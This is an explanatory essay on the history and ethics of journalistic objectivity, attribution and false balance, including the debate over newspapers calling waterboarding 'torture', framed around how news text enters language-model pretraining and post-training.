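# Journalistic objectivity, false balance and news text in the training of language models

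## How reporters came to attribute views, and how models are trained on text

Journalistic objectivity is the rule that reporters keep their own opinions out of news stories and rely on checkable facts and named sources. It is the main professional rule of American newsrooms and is weaker elsewhere. Two writing habits go with it: attribution, which assigns a claim or judgement to a source, and balance, which gives space to more than one side of a dispute. A reporter who follows the rule writes "Critics called the policy cruel; the minister called it necessary." A columnist, who is not bound by it, can write "The policy is cruel." The columnist has taken a moral position, meaning that she asserts in her own voice that something is right or wrong, while the reporter has passed on two moral positions without taking either.

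Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by predicting text that people have written, including news. People also ask them moral questions. The models may answer by taking a position, as a columnist would, or they may only report what critics and ministers think, even where the question calls for a position. If they only report others' views, the habit might come from the news they learned from, or developers might have trained it in afterwards. Telling which requires knowing what reporters do when they attribute views and what happens to their text in a training run.

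### From party papers to professional codes

Richard Salant, a former president of CBS News, stated the objectivity norm boldly when he said that his reporters present stories "from nobody's point of view", a line Delli Carpini (2020) quotes at the start of *News from Somewhere*. The press critic Jay Rosen disparagingly calls this claim the "view from nowhere". American journalism had no such norm for most of its history. *The objectivity norm in American journalism*, by the sociologist Michael Schudson (2001), finds only a business version of it among colonial printers. Benjamin Franklin wrote in 1731 that both sides of a dispute ought to get a hearing, and added that printers cheerfully serve all contending writers who pay them well. He was disclaiming responsibility as a tradesman for what he printed. His statement was not about how reporters should write, since the early papers printed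 whatever news came to them and sent nobody out to collect it.

After the conflict with England intensified in 1765, neutrality caused newspapers more trouble than partisanship, and for more than a century they served as party mouthpieces. As late as the 1890s, a standard Republican paper would call a Republican rally a "monster meeting" and often leave out the Democratic one, and Democratic papers did the reverse. Washington correspondents of the 1870s and 1880s routinely earned a second income as clerks to the congressional committees they wrote about. Most readers probably chose a paper for its slant, according to Jack Fuller in *News Values*. Journalists like to quote Adolph Ochs's promise, on taking over *The New York Times* in 1896, to give the news "without fear or favor", but Schudson points out that in the next paragraph Ochs committed the paper to sound money, tariff reform, low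 taxes and limited government.

Abraham Lincoln talked with reporters informally, but no reporter ever quoted him directly. By the First World War, reporters in the United States routinely interviewed people and printed what they said, which European reporters rarely did at the time. Interviews gave reporters statements they could attribute to other people and use in place of their own words.

The norm is still explained in both technological and commercial terms. The telegraph was expensive, so correspondents cut their prose down to facts. The wire services, of which the Associated Press (founded in 1846) is the best known, sold one report to papers of opposing parties and therefore needed copy that neither side would object to. Publishers could also make more money by selling to both Democrats and Republicans, and CJR's *Bias Busters* (2025) still describes objectivity as a selling point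 in a crowded market.

The best evidence that the telegraph made news more neutral comes from Donald Shaw's study of Wisconsin papers between 1852 and 1916. Between 1880 and 1884, the share of wire stories in campaign coverage rose from 47 to 89 percent, and measured bias fell sharply. But in the preceding decades the share had risen from zero to 47 percent while bias increased slightly. If the telegraph forced reporters to write neutrally, that earlier rise should have reduced bias too. Schudson, who examines the study closely, suspects that 1884 was simply an unusual election, in which many prominent Republican papers abandoned their party's candidate. He also notes that the Associated Press still prohibited its reporters from writing interviews in 1926, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the wire services taught other reporters to attribute views.

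He counters the commercial explanation by pointing to the growth of the market. Daily readership rose from 3.5 million in 1880 to 33 million in 1920, so almost any style was profitable, and the circulation leaders, William Randolph Hearst and Joseph Pulitzer, ran strident partisan papers.

Schudson's picture of florid, partisan prose in 1900 rests on his own reading of old newspapers, as he concedes. Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2004), in *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*, measured the language used to cover two scandals, Crédit Mobilier in the early 1870s and Teapot Dome in the 1920s, and found much less bias and charged language in the later coverage. Because the scandals were fifty years apart, the results fit a change in the 1880s as well as one in the 1910s. Historians also disagree about the date. *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of US Newspapers, 1880 to 1980* cites one who considers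 independent journalism well established by the mid-1880s and another who puts the break with the parties no earlier than 1896.

Schudson's deeper objection, which holds whatever the date turns out to be, is that telegraph bills and advertising revenue might explain why reporters wrote more neutrally, but not why journalists came to think it *wrong* to write otherwise. A practice can be common without being a norm. Most people like ice cream, for example, but nobody thinks that those who dislike it have failed in a duty.

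His own account starts from the occasions on which a group states its rules. Some of these occasions involve solidarity, and he links them to the sociologist Émile Durkheim. Groups celebrate themselves at conventions and banquets, and they distinguish themselves from outsiders. Other occasions involve control, and here he follows Max Weber. A trade that trains newcomers in batches needs rules it can teach, and bosses want rules that bind their subordinates.

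American newspapers had all of this by the 1920s. The outsiders were press agents, who had learned persuasion from the government's publicity campaign in the First World War. One critic counted nearly a thousand "bureaus of propaganda" in Washington by 1920, and journalists passed around estimates that half or more of the stories even in *The New York Times* began with a press agent. Reporters, who had only recently become independent of the political parties, wanted a way to show that no outside interest controlled them. Editors wanted to keep junior staff in check. Consistent with this, foreign correspondents, whom no editor could supervise, had far more freedom to offer judgements. In the 1930s publishers turned the objectivity norm against the newsroom union, asking how a reporter who joined it could be objective.

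All this explains why journalists wanted a code, though, as Schudson acknowledges, they could have adopted a different one. He traces the code's content to the surrounding culture, which admired science and distrusted parties. Until the 1890s the parties printed their own ballots and handed them to voters near the polls; by 1896 a state ballot listing every party's candidates had spread across the country. An even-handed news report suited people who voted that way. Schudson does not claim to know which of these cultural changes mattered most, and it is hard to see what evidence would settle the question.

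The American Society of Newspaper Editors' *Canons of Journalism*, adopted in 1922, contain the sentence "News reports should be free from opinion or bias of any kind" but not the word "objective". In *Objectivity In Journalism*, Streckfuss (1990) found the word in none of the nineteen newsroom codes collected in a 1925 book, and nowhere in the society's discussions of fairness before 1928. When journalists first used the word, it meant something more demanding than neutrality. The journalist Walter Lippmann, in the essays of *Liberty and the News* (1920), wanted reporters to learn from scientists to give a statement no more credit than it deserves and to have a feel for probabilities. On Streckfuss's reading, Lippmann and his allies believed that people are *not* objective and need a method to compensate. That meaning had been lost by the time most journalists used the word. If a minister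 claims that a policy saves money, a reporter using Lippmann's method checks the claim and may report that the policy does not, while a reporter who aims only for neutrality calls a critic for comment.

Outside the United States, the norm of objectivity arrived later and had less influence. Schudson cites a survey by Wolfgang Donsbach in which only a sixth of American reporters and editors also spent time writing commentary, against about half in Britain and Italy and more than 60 percent in Germany. French journalists thought of themselves as literary men and saw little need to separate fact from comment. Hallin and Mancini's *Comparing Media Systems* sorts eighteen Western democracies into three models of the relationship between press and politics, and the American system fits only one of them. News text from around the world therefore varies in style.

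American journalists also have a principled reason for saying little about right and wrong. According to Schudson's *Reluctant Stewards* (2013), they resist acting as moral guides because they believe that citizens in a democracy guide themselves. The public seems to want this restraint even more than journalists do. In a 2022 Pew poll that CJR reports, 76 percent of American adults agreed that journalists should always strive to give every side equal coverage, compared with 44 percent of journalists.

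### Five ways to stay out of the story

What does a reporter actually do to count as objective? The sociologist Gaye Tuchman (1972), in *A objectividade como ritual estratégico* (the Portuguese translation of her essay on objectivity as "strategic ritual"), spent two years on research among newspaper people, much of it watching a big-city daily at work. Reporters there wrote against deadlines, under the threat of libel suits, for a chain of editors who each guessed at the tastes of the next one up. They needed something to point to when anyone complained. By a ritual Tuchman means a routine that has little to do with the end it supposedly serves, as when nineteenth-century doctors bled patients to cure a fever. She describes five such procedures, and an invented story can hold them all:

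> The government will stop paying for night shelters on 1 March, the housing minister, Anne Dorr, announced on Tuesday *(ordering of facts)*. Ms Dorr called the policy necessary; critics called it cruel *(conflicting claims)*. The money now goes to crowded shelters: in Millbrook every bed was full on 81 nights last winter *(supporting evidence)*. A volunteer there called the announcement "a death sentence for somebody" *(quotation marks)*.
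>
> *Analysis, page 6: What the minister saves, and who pays (separation of news from opinion).*

Tuchman illustrates conflicting claims with a senator who says that the United States has fallen behind the Soviet Union in a particular type of missile. The reporter cannot check this before the deadline. But "the senator said A" is a fact even if A is false, and so is "the defence secretary said B" if the secretary replies. The reporter prints both claims without favouring either and leaves readers to work out who is telling the truth. In Tuchman's example, a committee chairman, a peace campaigner and a presidential spokesman then join the dispute, each with a claim that nobody can verify. She argues that the resulting story mostly encourages readers to believe whichever version they already liked. Presenting claims this way can also create a false balance when the evidence behind them is very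 unequal.

Reporters can support a judgement with facts. An editor questioned an obituary that called the dead man an exceptional musician, but was satisfied to learn that he had played with the march composer John Philip Sousa. In the invented story, "crowded" is a similar judgement, and the 81 nights are the evidence for it. Somebody still chose those facts, although journalists like to think that they speak for themselves.

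Quotation marks are the procedure that matters most for the contrast between the reporter and the columnist. After a delegation visited an official to demand action over the killing of Black students at Orangeburg, South Carolina, a reporter asked a clergyman in the group how the official had behaved. The clergyman answered carefully, and the reporter pressed him ("in other words, you are unhappy?") until he used the word "rudeness". The reporter later explained that he had wanted that word so that he would not have to call the official rude himself. Another reporter, who sympathised with an anti-draft rally and knew that his editors did not, filled his account with quoted phrases he agreed with, and the editors praised the piece. Attribution therefore presents moral judgement as someone else's rather than keeping it out of the news, and the reporter may have chosen that person.

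Reporters put the most important information in the first paragraph and the rest in declining order of importance. They find this ordering the hardest choice to defend, because they can't attribute it to a source and can only appeal to their professional "news judgement". A reporter who covered a draft rally led with the size of the crowd and thought a rival paper biased for leading with an outbreak of violence. His rival would presumably have answered that the violence was the hard fact.

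Newspapers separate news from opinion by putting editorials on their own page and labelling pieces in which a reporter interprets events as "analysis". Tuchman asked the journalists she studied how an objective story differs from an analysis, and they found this the hardest of her questions to answer. One editor talked for ten minutes before deciding that the difference lay in the number and degree of undocumented value judgements, which implies that ordinary news contains some too.

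Tuchman concludes that the procedures show an attempt at objectivity but cannot show that anyone has achieved it. She wrote about American newspapers of the 1960s and early 1970s, and her incidents lean towards stories that editors criticised, since editors explained their dislikes but seldom their praise. Still, the five devices are visible in print whatever the writer intended, so a reader can count them and a program can imitate them.

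### Where reporters speak in their own voice

Tuchman noticed that some statements needed none of this protection, because editors accepted what everybody knew to be true. But a forecast that contradicted common sense did not count as factual. When the young John F. Kennedy, reporting from Britain after the war, predicted that Winston Churchill's party would lose the election, his employer nearly accused him of being insane.

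The press scholar Daniel Hallin turned this kind of observation into a diagram, a small circle inside a larger one, in his 1986 book *The "Uncensored War"*. *Audience Atomization Overcome*, a 2009 post on Rosen's blog PressThink, quotes his description of each region.

The sphere of legitimate controversy is the ring between the two circles. It includes elections, legislative debates and the shelter story, and objectivity and balance are the chief virtues in covering them. The sphere of deviance, outside the outer circle, contains people and views that journalists and the political mainstream consider "unworthy of being heard". Reporters ignore such views or present them as unacceptable. According to MediaSmarts' *The Hidden News*, support for the death penalty mostly falls in this sphere in Canada but is an ordinary controversy in the United States.

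At the centre is the sphere of consensus, which includes the American Constitution and propositions such as "Lincoln was a great president". Hallin writes that journalists in this sphere feel no need "either to present opposing views or to remain disinterested observers". They assert values in their own voice. If a man robs the collection box at the Millbrook shelter, the local paper can call the theft heartless without quoting someone who defends it. Schudson gives the more everyday example of the sports page, where reporters openly back the local team. Readers would see a Chicago paper as treacherous if it treated the visitors as warmly as the Bulls.

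News writing therefore contains moral positions. Journalists attribute moral judgements when they see a live dispute and assert them when they see none. What they treat as disputed also changes over time. According to MediaSmarts, marriage equality moved from deviance through controversy to consensus in Canadian news within a few decades, so an archive of Canadian papers will hold all three treatments of the question. PressThink adds that journalists rarely announce such a move and often could not explain it, so the text does not state which sphere its author had in mind.

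### From text to chatbot

A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to everything that might come next. It works in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. "Critics called the policy cruel" comes to five or six of them. At the start its probabilities are worthless. Training consists of showing the model real text, one token after another, and adjusting its internal numbers so that the token that really came next would have been a little more probable. The usual measure of error at each step is

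loss = −ln p(next token | all the tokens before it).

Suppose the text runs "Critics called the policy" and the next word is "cruel". If the model gives "cruel" a probability of 0.02, its loss on that word is about 3.9. If training raises the probability to 0.10, the loss drops to about 2.3. The loss does not depend on whether the policy was cruel. The model learns what tends to follow "Critics called the policy", and separately what tends to follow "The policy is". It can also learn which kinds of document use which phrase, because a dateline at the top of a page helps to predict the rest of it. The style typical of a kind of text, such as a news report, encyclopedia or forum post, is called its register.

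This first and longest stage is called pretraining, and the text it uses is the pretraining corpus. Most of a typical corpus is collected by a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Developers run their own crawlers or download free collections from the non-profit Common Crawl. Crawlers miss some news because paywalls can block them and many publishers post a file telling them to stay away, though not all crawlers comply. Some developers recover part of this news by paying publishers for access to their archives.

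Filtering software then strips out menus and advertisements, sorts pages by language, and discards those that are too short or repetitive. Often it also scores each page for quality, for instance by its resemblance to text the developer already trusts, so the choice of trusted text favours some registers over others. Another filter deletes near-duplicates, which particularly affects news because three hundred local sites may carry the same wire report. The filter keeps one copy if it detects the duplicates, but many may get through if each site has rewritten the opening.

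The last step is weighting, in which developers decide how often to draw on each source. Suppose a corpus contains 900 billion tokens of general web pages and 100 billion tokens of news, and the training run is 1,000 billion tokens. If the developer sets news at 20 percent of the run, twice its share of the corpus, the model is trained on every news article twice and about a ninth of the web pages go unused. Working out how much news went into a model therefore requires knowing news's share of the training run, which a list of sources doesn't give.

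Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given the line "Is the policy cruel?", it may continue with more questions, as if the line came from a survey, or with an angry reply, as if it came from a forum.

Post-training turns the model into an assistant. In one common method, developers write or collect example answers and train the model to predict them, using the same loss as before. In another, people or other models compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and training then makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers can also reward answers that pass an automatic check, such as a computer program that runs correctly. The examples and comparisons are usually based on a written policy on how the assistant should behave, which may well cover moral and political questions. The result is a chat model, which researchers also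 call an instruct or instruction-tuned model. Most people mean this kind of model when they talk about asking an AI something.

Since several chat models can be trained from one base model, researchers can ask a model the same question before and after post-training. A habit that is present before post-training cannot have come from it, while one that appears only afterwards probably did. The comparison is imperfect because some developers mix example answers into the last part of pretraining, and recent web pages contain a lot of text written by chat models, so a base model may already have some of an assistant's habits before post-training.

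## Whether reporters should be neutral

In March 2023 Martin Baron, a former editor of *The Boston Globe* and *The Washington Post*, told an audience at Brandeis University that he would defend objectivity, which he called a "terribly unpopular" thing to do in his profession. The speech became an essay, *We want objective judges and doctors. Why not journalists too?* (2023), aimed mostly at other journalists.

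Many of them reject the idea that reporters should be neutral, but Baron does not hold that view either. That autumn he told students that balance and objectivity differ, according to the NYU Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Marty Baron Shares Insights on His Career, The State of Journalism* (2023). In a talk covered in the Harvard Gazette's *Warning for journalists* (2024), he blamed much of the dispute on people who confuse objectivity with neutrality.

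The confusion arises easily because "objective" can describe either how a reporter investigates or how she writes up what she finds. A reporter might spend a month at the Millbrook shelter, test everything that the minister and her critics say, and then write that ending the funding is cruel. She investigated objectively, but a news editor would reject that sentence because it states her own judgment.

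### A method for people who have opinions

Baron (2024), in *The Case for Objective, Investigative, and Local Journalism*, returns to Lippmann's idea of a method that compensates for reporters' prejudices. He quotes Lippmann's call for "as impartial an investigation of the facts as is humanly possible" and takes it to require an open mind, a rigorous method and the courage to state findings plainly. Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel hold much the same view in *The Elements of Journalism* (2001), a widely taught handbook that lists verification among the principles of journalism but not neutrality or balance. Rosenstiel later said of journalists that "their methods of reporting had to be objective because they never could be."

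If objectivity means guarding against one's own biases, reporters can have opinions and still be objective. Researchers who test a drug often hide from the doctors which patients are getting it, because the doctors' hope that it will work could bias their judgment. Baron makes a similar argument about judges, jurors, detectives, doctors and lenders. They all have prejudices, but journalists still expect them to be objective and expose them when they are not.

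Baron's comparison of reporters to judges and doctors supports less than he suggests. Judges give a verdict after hearing both sides, and doctors give a diagnosis after weighing the evidence, rather than merely reporting that opinions differ. They are therefore good models for keeping an open mind during an investigation and speaking plainly after it, which is what Baron wants where facts are concerned. But reporters have no agreed code, comparable to the statutes a judge applies, for deciding whether a minister's policy is cruel. Baron also wants reporters to act on moral commitments by defending democracy, giving special attention to the least fortunate, and opposing intolerance and abuses of power. A minister who has just cut funding for night shelters might question such a reporter's impartiality.

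A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of *The New York Times*, prefers the word "independence", by which he means following the facts wherever they lead. *Journalism's Essential Value* (2023), his essay in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, argues for independence largely on the grounds that it helps correct errors. *Times* reporters are supposed to confirm information with several sources, let people they accuse respond, and correct mistakes in public. One reporter interviewed four young sisters in a refugee camp for the Rohingya, a Muslim minority persecuted by Myanmar's army. The girls said that soldiers had killed their mother and taken away their father. After days of more reporting, the reporter found that little of this was true, and that families in the camp exaggerated their losses to compete for aid. The larger story of persecution was accurate, and a reporter who cared only about that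 story would have had no reason to keep checking. In a similar case, foreign leaders blamed Venezuela's government for burning an aid convoy, but video footage suggested that a protester's stray petrol bomb had started the fire.

Sulzberger admits that the *Times* has also deferred to conventional wisdom that turned out to be false, including the belief that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. He counts these cases as failures to practise independence. That may be right, but if every mistake is counted as a lack of independence, no mistake can be evidence against the method. A stronger defence would show that newsrooms that practise independence make fewer mistakes than newsrooms with a cause. Sulzberger offers one example, Fox News, where a lawsuit by the voting-machine company Dominion exposed how far the network had gone to please its audience. But Fox is an easy example to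 criticize, and he himself praises several outlets that are open about their aims, such as the Marshall Project, which campaigns for criminal justice reform.

His other argument is that readers who disagree about politics need some facts in common and can be trusted to draw their own conclusions. In 2018 the *Times* reported that Rod Rosenstein, the official overseeing the investigation into Russian interference, had suggested secretly recording President Trump. Many of Trump's opponents were furious, because the story gave him an excuse to fire Rosenstein. Someone could believe the story and still want it suppressed. A newspaper that gave in to such demands would be choosing which facts to report by their political effects, and readers on the other side would have good reason to stop believing it.

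Sulzberger regards some moral claims as settled, for example that racism is wrong, that women deserve equal rights and that people shouldn't be tortured. He regards other questions as open, including whether universities should consider race in admissions and what methods of coercion are acceptable in a war zone. When a question is seriously contested in politics, he wants journalists to lean towards treating it as open.

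### The view from nowhere

The philosopher Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) is about how one person can hold a personal and an objective view of the world at once, not about newspapers. Nagel describes how people get a more objective view by stepping back from their own position and treating it as one more thing to explain. Someone who finds a room cold can consider its temperature, and then why a body like hers feels that temperature as cold. Nagel values this stepping back, but he also thinks that it leaves things out, such as what the cold is like for the person who feels it, and that nobody can live entirely at such a distance.

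Jay Rosen uses "the view from nowhere" to criticize journalists who seek the public's trust by saying, in effect, "I don't have a point of view, I don't have a starting point". Unlike Nagel's thinker, who tries to get away from her own perspective, Rosen's journalist merely denies having one. Boing Boing's *Jay Rosen* (2011) links this criticism to an admission by the reporter Peter Goodman, who described routinely "laundering my own views" by getting someone at a think tank to say what he wanted to tell the reader. Tuchman's reporter did the same by pressing a clergyman until he said "rudeness".

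Donna Haraway, a historian of science, had made a more general version of the charge in her essay *Situated Knowledges* (1988). She called the pretence of seeing everything from no position a "god trick". In her view, every observer sees from a body, in a place, with particular instruments, and the people who forget this are usually those whose position the culture treats as standard. She also rejected relativism, the idea that any account is as good as any other, because it seemed to her another way of claiming to see from nowhere. She wanted to keep the word "objectivity" for partial accounts whose authors say where they stand and take responsibility for it.

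Lewis Raven Wallace, a transgender reporter for the public radio programme *Marketplace*, argued in a January 2017 blog post that a trans journalist could not be neutral in a debate about trans people's humanity. The programme fired him over the post. In *The View from Somewhere* (2019), he argues that what counts as neutral shifts with political power, and that editors have used the standard of neutrality to discipline reporters whose own lives are the subject of the dispute.

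Sulzberger concedes much of this, including that news organisations told minority journalists they couldn't fairly cover their own communities and rarely asked whether white men could. He answers that independence never required reporters to be blank slates. A reporter who grew up where the police stopped people for their race may read police statements more shrewdly than her colleagues, and she goes wrong only if she starts to dismiss them all. He would presumably accept most of what Haraway says about observers. But he doesn't think journalists should announce their views, because people who write from a declared position can become surer of it and start to mistake it for fact.

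Hardly anybody in this dispute believes that a reporter can be neutral in her own mind. Defenders of objectivity think that trying to be fair still improves the work, while Rosen and Wallace think that much of the effort goes into looking fair. Both can happen in the same newsroom, and a general argument about human bias won't show which is more common.

### What "moral clarity" asked for

In June 2020, weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, Wesley Lowery published the opinion piece *A Reckoning Over Objectivity, Led by Black Journalists* in the *Times*. Lowery, a Black reporter who had won a Pulitzer Prize for work on police shootings, asked journalists to stop promising never to show a personal bias. In a passage reprinted by the blog Pixel Envy, he asked them to promise instead accuracy and a willingness to seek out people they disagree with and ask hard questions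 of those they agree with. He said this would take "moral clarity", a phrase that became the name of a movement.

One of his examples was "officer-involved shooting", a term from police press offices that newspapers repeat instead of writing "police shooting". He also wanted reporters to say so when a politician uses racist stereotypes. News organisations had avoided the word "racist" for Trump's demand that a group of congresswomen "go back" to other countries. He attributed both habits to editors who imagined a white reader and asked what that reader would find objective.

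"Police shooting" is more accurate, and neither Baron nor Sulzberger would object to it. But "racist" both describes a remark and condemns it, so a reporter who uses the word has taken a moral position, no matter how good her evidence is.

The replies mostly attacked the second demand. Reason's *Journalists Abandoning 'Objectivity' for 'Moral Clarity'* predicted that journalists would scold more and get more wrong. The historian David Greenberg wrote in 2022 that working out the right moral position on a policy is nearly always difficult, and certainly beyond a daily reporter working at speed. This is a serious point, because a reporter can call the ministry and check a budget figure in an hour but can't check whether the policy is unjust in the same way.

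Lowery says his critics were answering a view he doesn't hold. In his 2023 essay in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, he objects to how newsrooms apply the principle of objectivity, not to the principle itself. He quotes Dean Baquet, a former executive editor of the *Times*, who understood him to be saying "if that's your definition of objectivity, you're not living up to it." He repeats this in *On journalistic "objectivity"* (2026), where he denies ever having proposed to replace objectivity and complains that Greenberg wrote at length about his beliefs without calling him for comment. His critics misread the opinion piece, but a tweet he posted in June 2020 does support them. In it, he called both-sides journalism a failed experiment and wanted to rebuild the industry on moral clarity.

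Leonard Downie Jr., another former executive editor of the *Post*, and Andrew Heyward, a former president of CBS News, went further than Lowery and gave up the word "objectivity". For their report *Beyond Objectivity* (2023), they and their students at Arizona State University interviewed more than 75 editors, reporters and other experts. Kathleen Carroll, who used to run the Associated Press, said that she had avoided "objective" since the early 1970s because she wanted to know by whose standards something was objective. Emilio Garcia-Ruiz of the *San Francisco Chronicle* summed up his younger colleagues' view as "Objectivity has got to go." Others resisted this view. A senior *Post* journalist described young reporters who wanted their own language in stories and thought objectivity "morally bankrupt". His editor, Sally Buzbee, agreed that advocacy in newsrooms was a real issue, though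 she too had stopped using the word "objectivity". Downie and Heyward chose prominent people to interview, so the interviews show what arguments were circulating but not how many journalists hold them.

The recommendations are milder than the title. Newsrooms should

- move "beyond accuracy to truth";
- make real use of the diversity and identities of their staff;
- set a credible policy on what journalists may do in politics and on social media;
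- concentrate on original reporting;
- show readers how they did the work;
- write down their core values.

Baron could agree with nearly all of this. Downie still wants reporters to stay nonpartisan, keep out of advocacy groups and avoid airing opinions on controversial issues, according to the First Amendment Coalition's summary of his essay about the report. A reporter who followed his advice in Millbrook would examine the minister's figures more closely and explain how she had checked them, but she would probably still write "critics called the policy cruel".

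### What four newspapers called waterboarding

This leaves open what reporters should do when the accurate word is also damning. Newspapers faced that problem after 2004, when they began to report that American interrogators had waterboarded prisoners, causing a sensation of drowning to make them talk.

For *Torture at Times* (Desai, Pineda and colleagues, 2010), four Harvard students searched the archives of the four American newspapers with the highest circulation for "waterboarding" and its older names, such as "water cure". They got 14,589 results, and had 668 articles left after removing passing mentions, reviews, letters and irrelevant stories, such as those about municipal water boards. Coders recorded whether each article called the practice torture in its own voice or clearly implied that it was. If it did neither, they noted whether it used another condemning word such as "inhuman",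 a softer one such as "harsh", or no description. They recorded separately whether the article quoted somebody else calling it torture. Independent readers who recoded samples agreed with the original coders at least 80 percent of the time, and usually about 90.

The table gives the share of news articles that called waterboarding torture or implied it.

| Newspaper | Early 20th century | 1930s to about 2000 | 2000s, to 2008 |
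|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 10 of 84 (12%) | 44 of 54 (81%) | 2 of 143 (1%) |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 8 of 43 (19%) | 26 of 27 (96%) | 3 of 63 (5%) |
| *Wall Street Journal* | – | 1 of 2 | 1 of 63 (2%) |
| *USA Today* | – | – | 0 of 18 |

One of the two recent *New York Times* articles was about Chile, and the one in the *Journal* was about East Germany. The *New York Times* mostly used "harsh" instead of "torture", including in 53 of the 65 articles in which it described waterboarding in softer terms. The papers often paired such words with attribution. Of all 66 *New York Times* news articles that used a softer term, 30 also quoted someone who called waterboarding torture.

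The students also sorted the articles by which country had used waterboarding. The *New York Times* called it torture or implied that it was in 28 of 33 articles about its use by other countries and in 16 of 208 about its use by the United States. The *Los Angeles Times* did so in 21 of 23 articles about other countries and in 9 of 79 about the United States.

They conclude that newspapers abandoned a consensus of almost a century. Their own counts don't fully support that, since both papers also mostly avoided the word "torture" in the early 1900s, when American soldiers were using the water cure in the Philippines. Of the *New York Times* articles about waterboarding by Americans, 133 concerned the war on terror, and one of those used or implied the word. The paper called it torture in 15 of the other 75, or 20 percent, compared with 85 percent of articles about waterboarding by foreigners.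 The change after 2004 looks more like a second case of an old habit, in which papers become careful about the word when their own country is accused, than the end of a long tradition.

Editors at the *New York Times* were cautious because senior officials of the Bush administration insisted that the practice wasn't torture. The paper had a policy for cases "when using a word amounts to taking sides in a political dispute", according to a statement quoted in The American Prospect. Reporters would describe the practice vividly, mention that international covenants condemn it, and let readers decide. The American Prospect also reports that Bill Keller, then the executive editor, called the study "somewhat misleading and tendentious" because it measured only whether the paper had embraced a "politically correct term of art".

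A better defence of the policy is that political campaigns try to win arguments by getting newspapers to adopt their vocabulary. Sulzberger gives this as the reason *Times* reporters avoid "pro-life" and "pro-choice". They generally call a Palestinian who attacks Israelis a "militant", and get complaints from people who want "terrorist" and from people who want "freedom fighter". An editor who allowed "torture" because she was sure it was accurate would have to explain why she refused the next word that somebody was equally sure of. The policy also did not hide the facts. A commenter on Rosen's blog pointed out that stories Rosen had cited as evasive contained the word "torture", in one case in the headline.

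But foreign governments deny torturing people too, and the papers seldom avoided the word "torture" on that account. Adweek's *'Torture' Diction Debate Draws In NYT's Keller* relays a blogger's finding that Keller, reporting from the Soviet Union, wrote of "torture" there without mentioning any government that questioned the term. In 2010 the *Times* printed an obituary of Eileen Nearne, a prisoner whom the Gestapo had held under ice-cold water until she began to black out. Harper's (2010) parodied the paper's policy by rewriting the passage so that she underwent "enhanced interrogation techniques" which critics of the German government sometimes called torture. Nobody would think the rewritten version more neutral than the original. The policy applied to disputes within American politics, where a government can create the dispute simply by denying the charge.

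### Whether "which critics call torture" is a judgement

The phrase is true, and the reporter who writes it has not said that waterboarding is wrong. But she has told readers, on her own authority, that the classification is in doubt and that the people who make it are "critics", when she might have named treaties or courts. Readers also assume that a reporter attributes a claim because she can't vouch for it herself, since a reporter who could see that a bridge had collapsed would normally say so without attributing it to critics.

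Keller could have vouched for the claim that waterboarding is torture. "Of course, I regard waterboarding as torture," he told the journalist Glenn Greenwald in 2013, in an exchange that PressThink's *Wrong side of your Orwell, mister editor* (2014) reprints. He added that a reader who got a vivid description and an account of the legal debate was fully equipped to reach a conclusion without the word. This is probably true of an attentive reader who reads the whole article, and less true of one who sees "harsh interrogation methods" in the second paragraph and stops there.

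Rosen calls what the editors were doing "the production of innocence", meaning a public show of having no side. He notes that "torture" could appear in the *Times* if it came from a source, a human rights report, a columnist or the paper's own editorials, 11 out of 20 of which used or implied the word between 2005 and 2008. Only the news staff could not use it in their own voice. So readers still saw the loaded term, and the rule mostly determined who would take responsibility for it.

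*The "Torturous" Struggle to State a Fact*, from the University of Wisconsin's Center for Journalism Ethics, makes the most useful proposal. It argues that objectivity itself requires reporters to use the word "torture". A reporter may use a loaded term if it has a clear definition with agreed central examples and she can show that the facts fit. The United Nations convention defines torture as severe pain or suffering inflicted intentionally for purposes such as getting information, and waterboarding meets that definition. Calling it torture leaves open whether torture could ever be justified.

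In principle, a reporter can call a practice torture without saying whether it is wrong. In practice, nearly everybody agrees that torture is wrong, so whoever calls a practice torture has all but condemned it, and anyone who wants to defend the practice has to deny that it is torture. Because people agree on the moral rule, they argue about the definition instead. Sulzberger's lists have the same problem, since he treats the wrongness of torture as settled and the acceptable methods of coercion in wartime as open. An editor with a waterboarding story must decide which of these questions it falls under before she can apply his advice, and that is the judgement that attribution was supposed to let her avoid.

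The Wisconsin test at least requires the reporter to give reasons that others can check. It would allow "torture" and "police shooting", but probably not "cruel" as a description of a housing budget, because the minister and her critics do not share a definition of the word or a set of clear cases. Attributing the word to whoever used it would accurately reflect that disagreement.

The *Times* changed its rule in August 2014. Baquet, by then the executive editor, announced that it would write "torture" where "we know for sure" that interrogators had inflicted pain to get information. According to Democracy Now!, he explained that the Justice Department would not be prosecuting anyone, so the debate had become less about the law than about whether the methods had worked. That is an odd reason for a newspaper to give, because the interrogators' actions had not changed, only the harm the word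 was likely to do them.

### Whether neutrality earns trust

Baron and Sulzberger both say that the public expects objectivity and that journalists lose the public's confidence without it. Lowery says that people whom the papers covered inaccurately never had that confidence. On the first day of a college course, he asked his students whether the press had ever covered a community they belonged to, such as a school or a church. Every student raised a hand, and nearly all of them had found the coverage bad.

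Americans say they want balance, by a much wider margin than journalists do, but they doubt they are getting it. In Pew polls cited by CJR, 77 percent of adults in 2024 thought news organisations tend to favour one side, and the share with at least some trust in national news organisations fell from 76 percent in 2016 to 56 percent in 2025.

Sulzberger's account of those years could support either side. He says reporters began using plainer language and calling Trump's false statements false, which means trust fell while they became less neutral. But over the same period the president was calling them enemies of the people, and social media were changing how people got the news. Sulzberger's figures suggest that politics had a lot to do with the decline, since 70 percent of Democrats and 14 percent of Republicans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the media. He accepts that a paper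 which reports plainly that Trump lost the 2020 election will look biased to people who believe he won. Attributing the result to election officials would please those readers more but make the paper less deserving of their trust.

Polls like these can't separate the causes. To do that, researchers would have to give similar readers two versions of the same story, one with "torture" and one with "which critics call torture", and ask how much they trust each. They would also need to test whether readers understood what had happened, because vagueness can make readers trust a story more.

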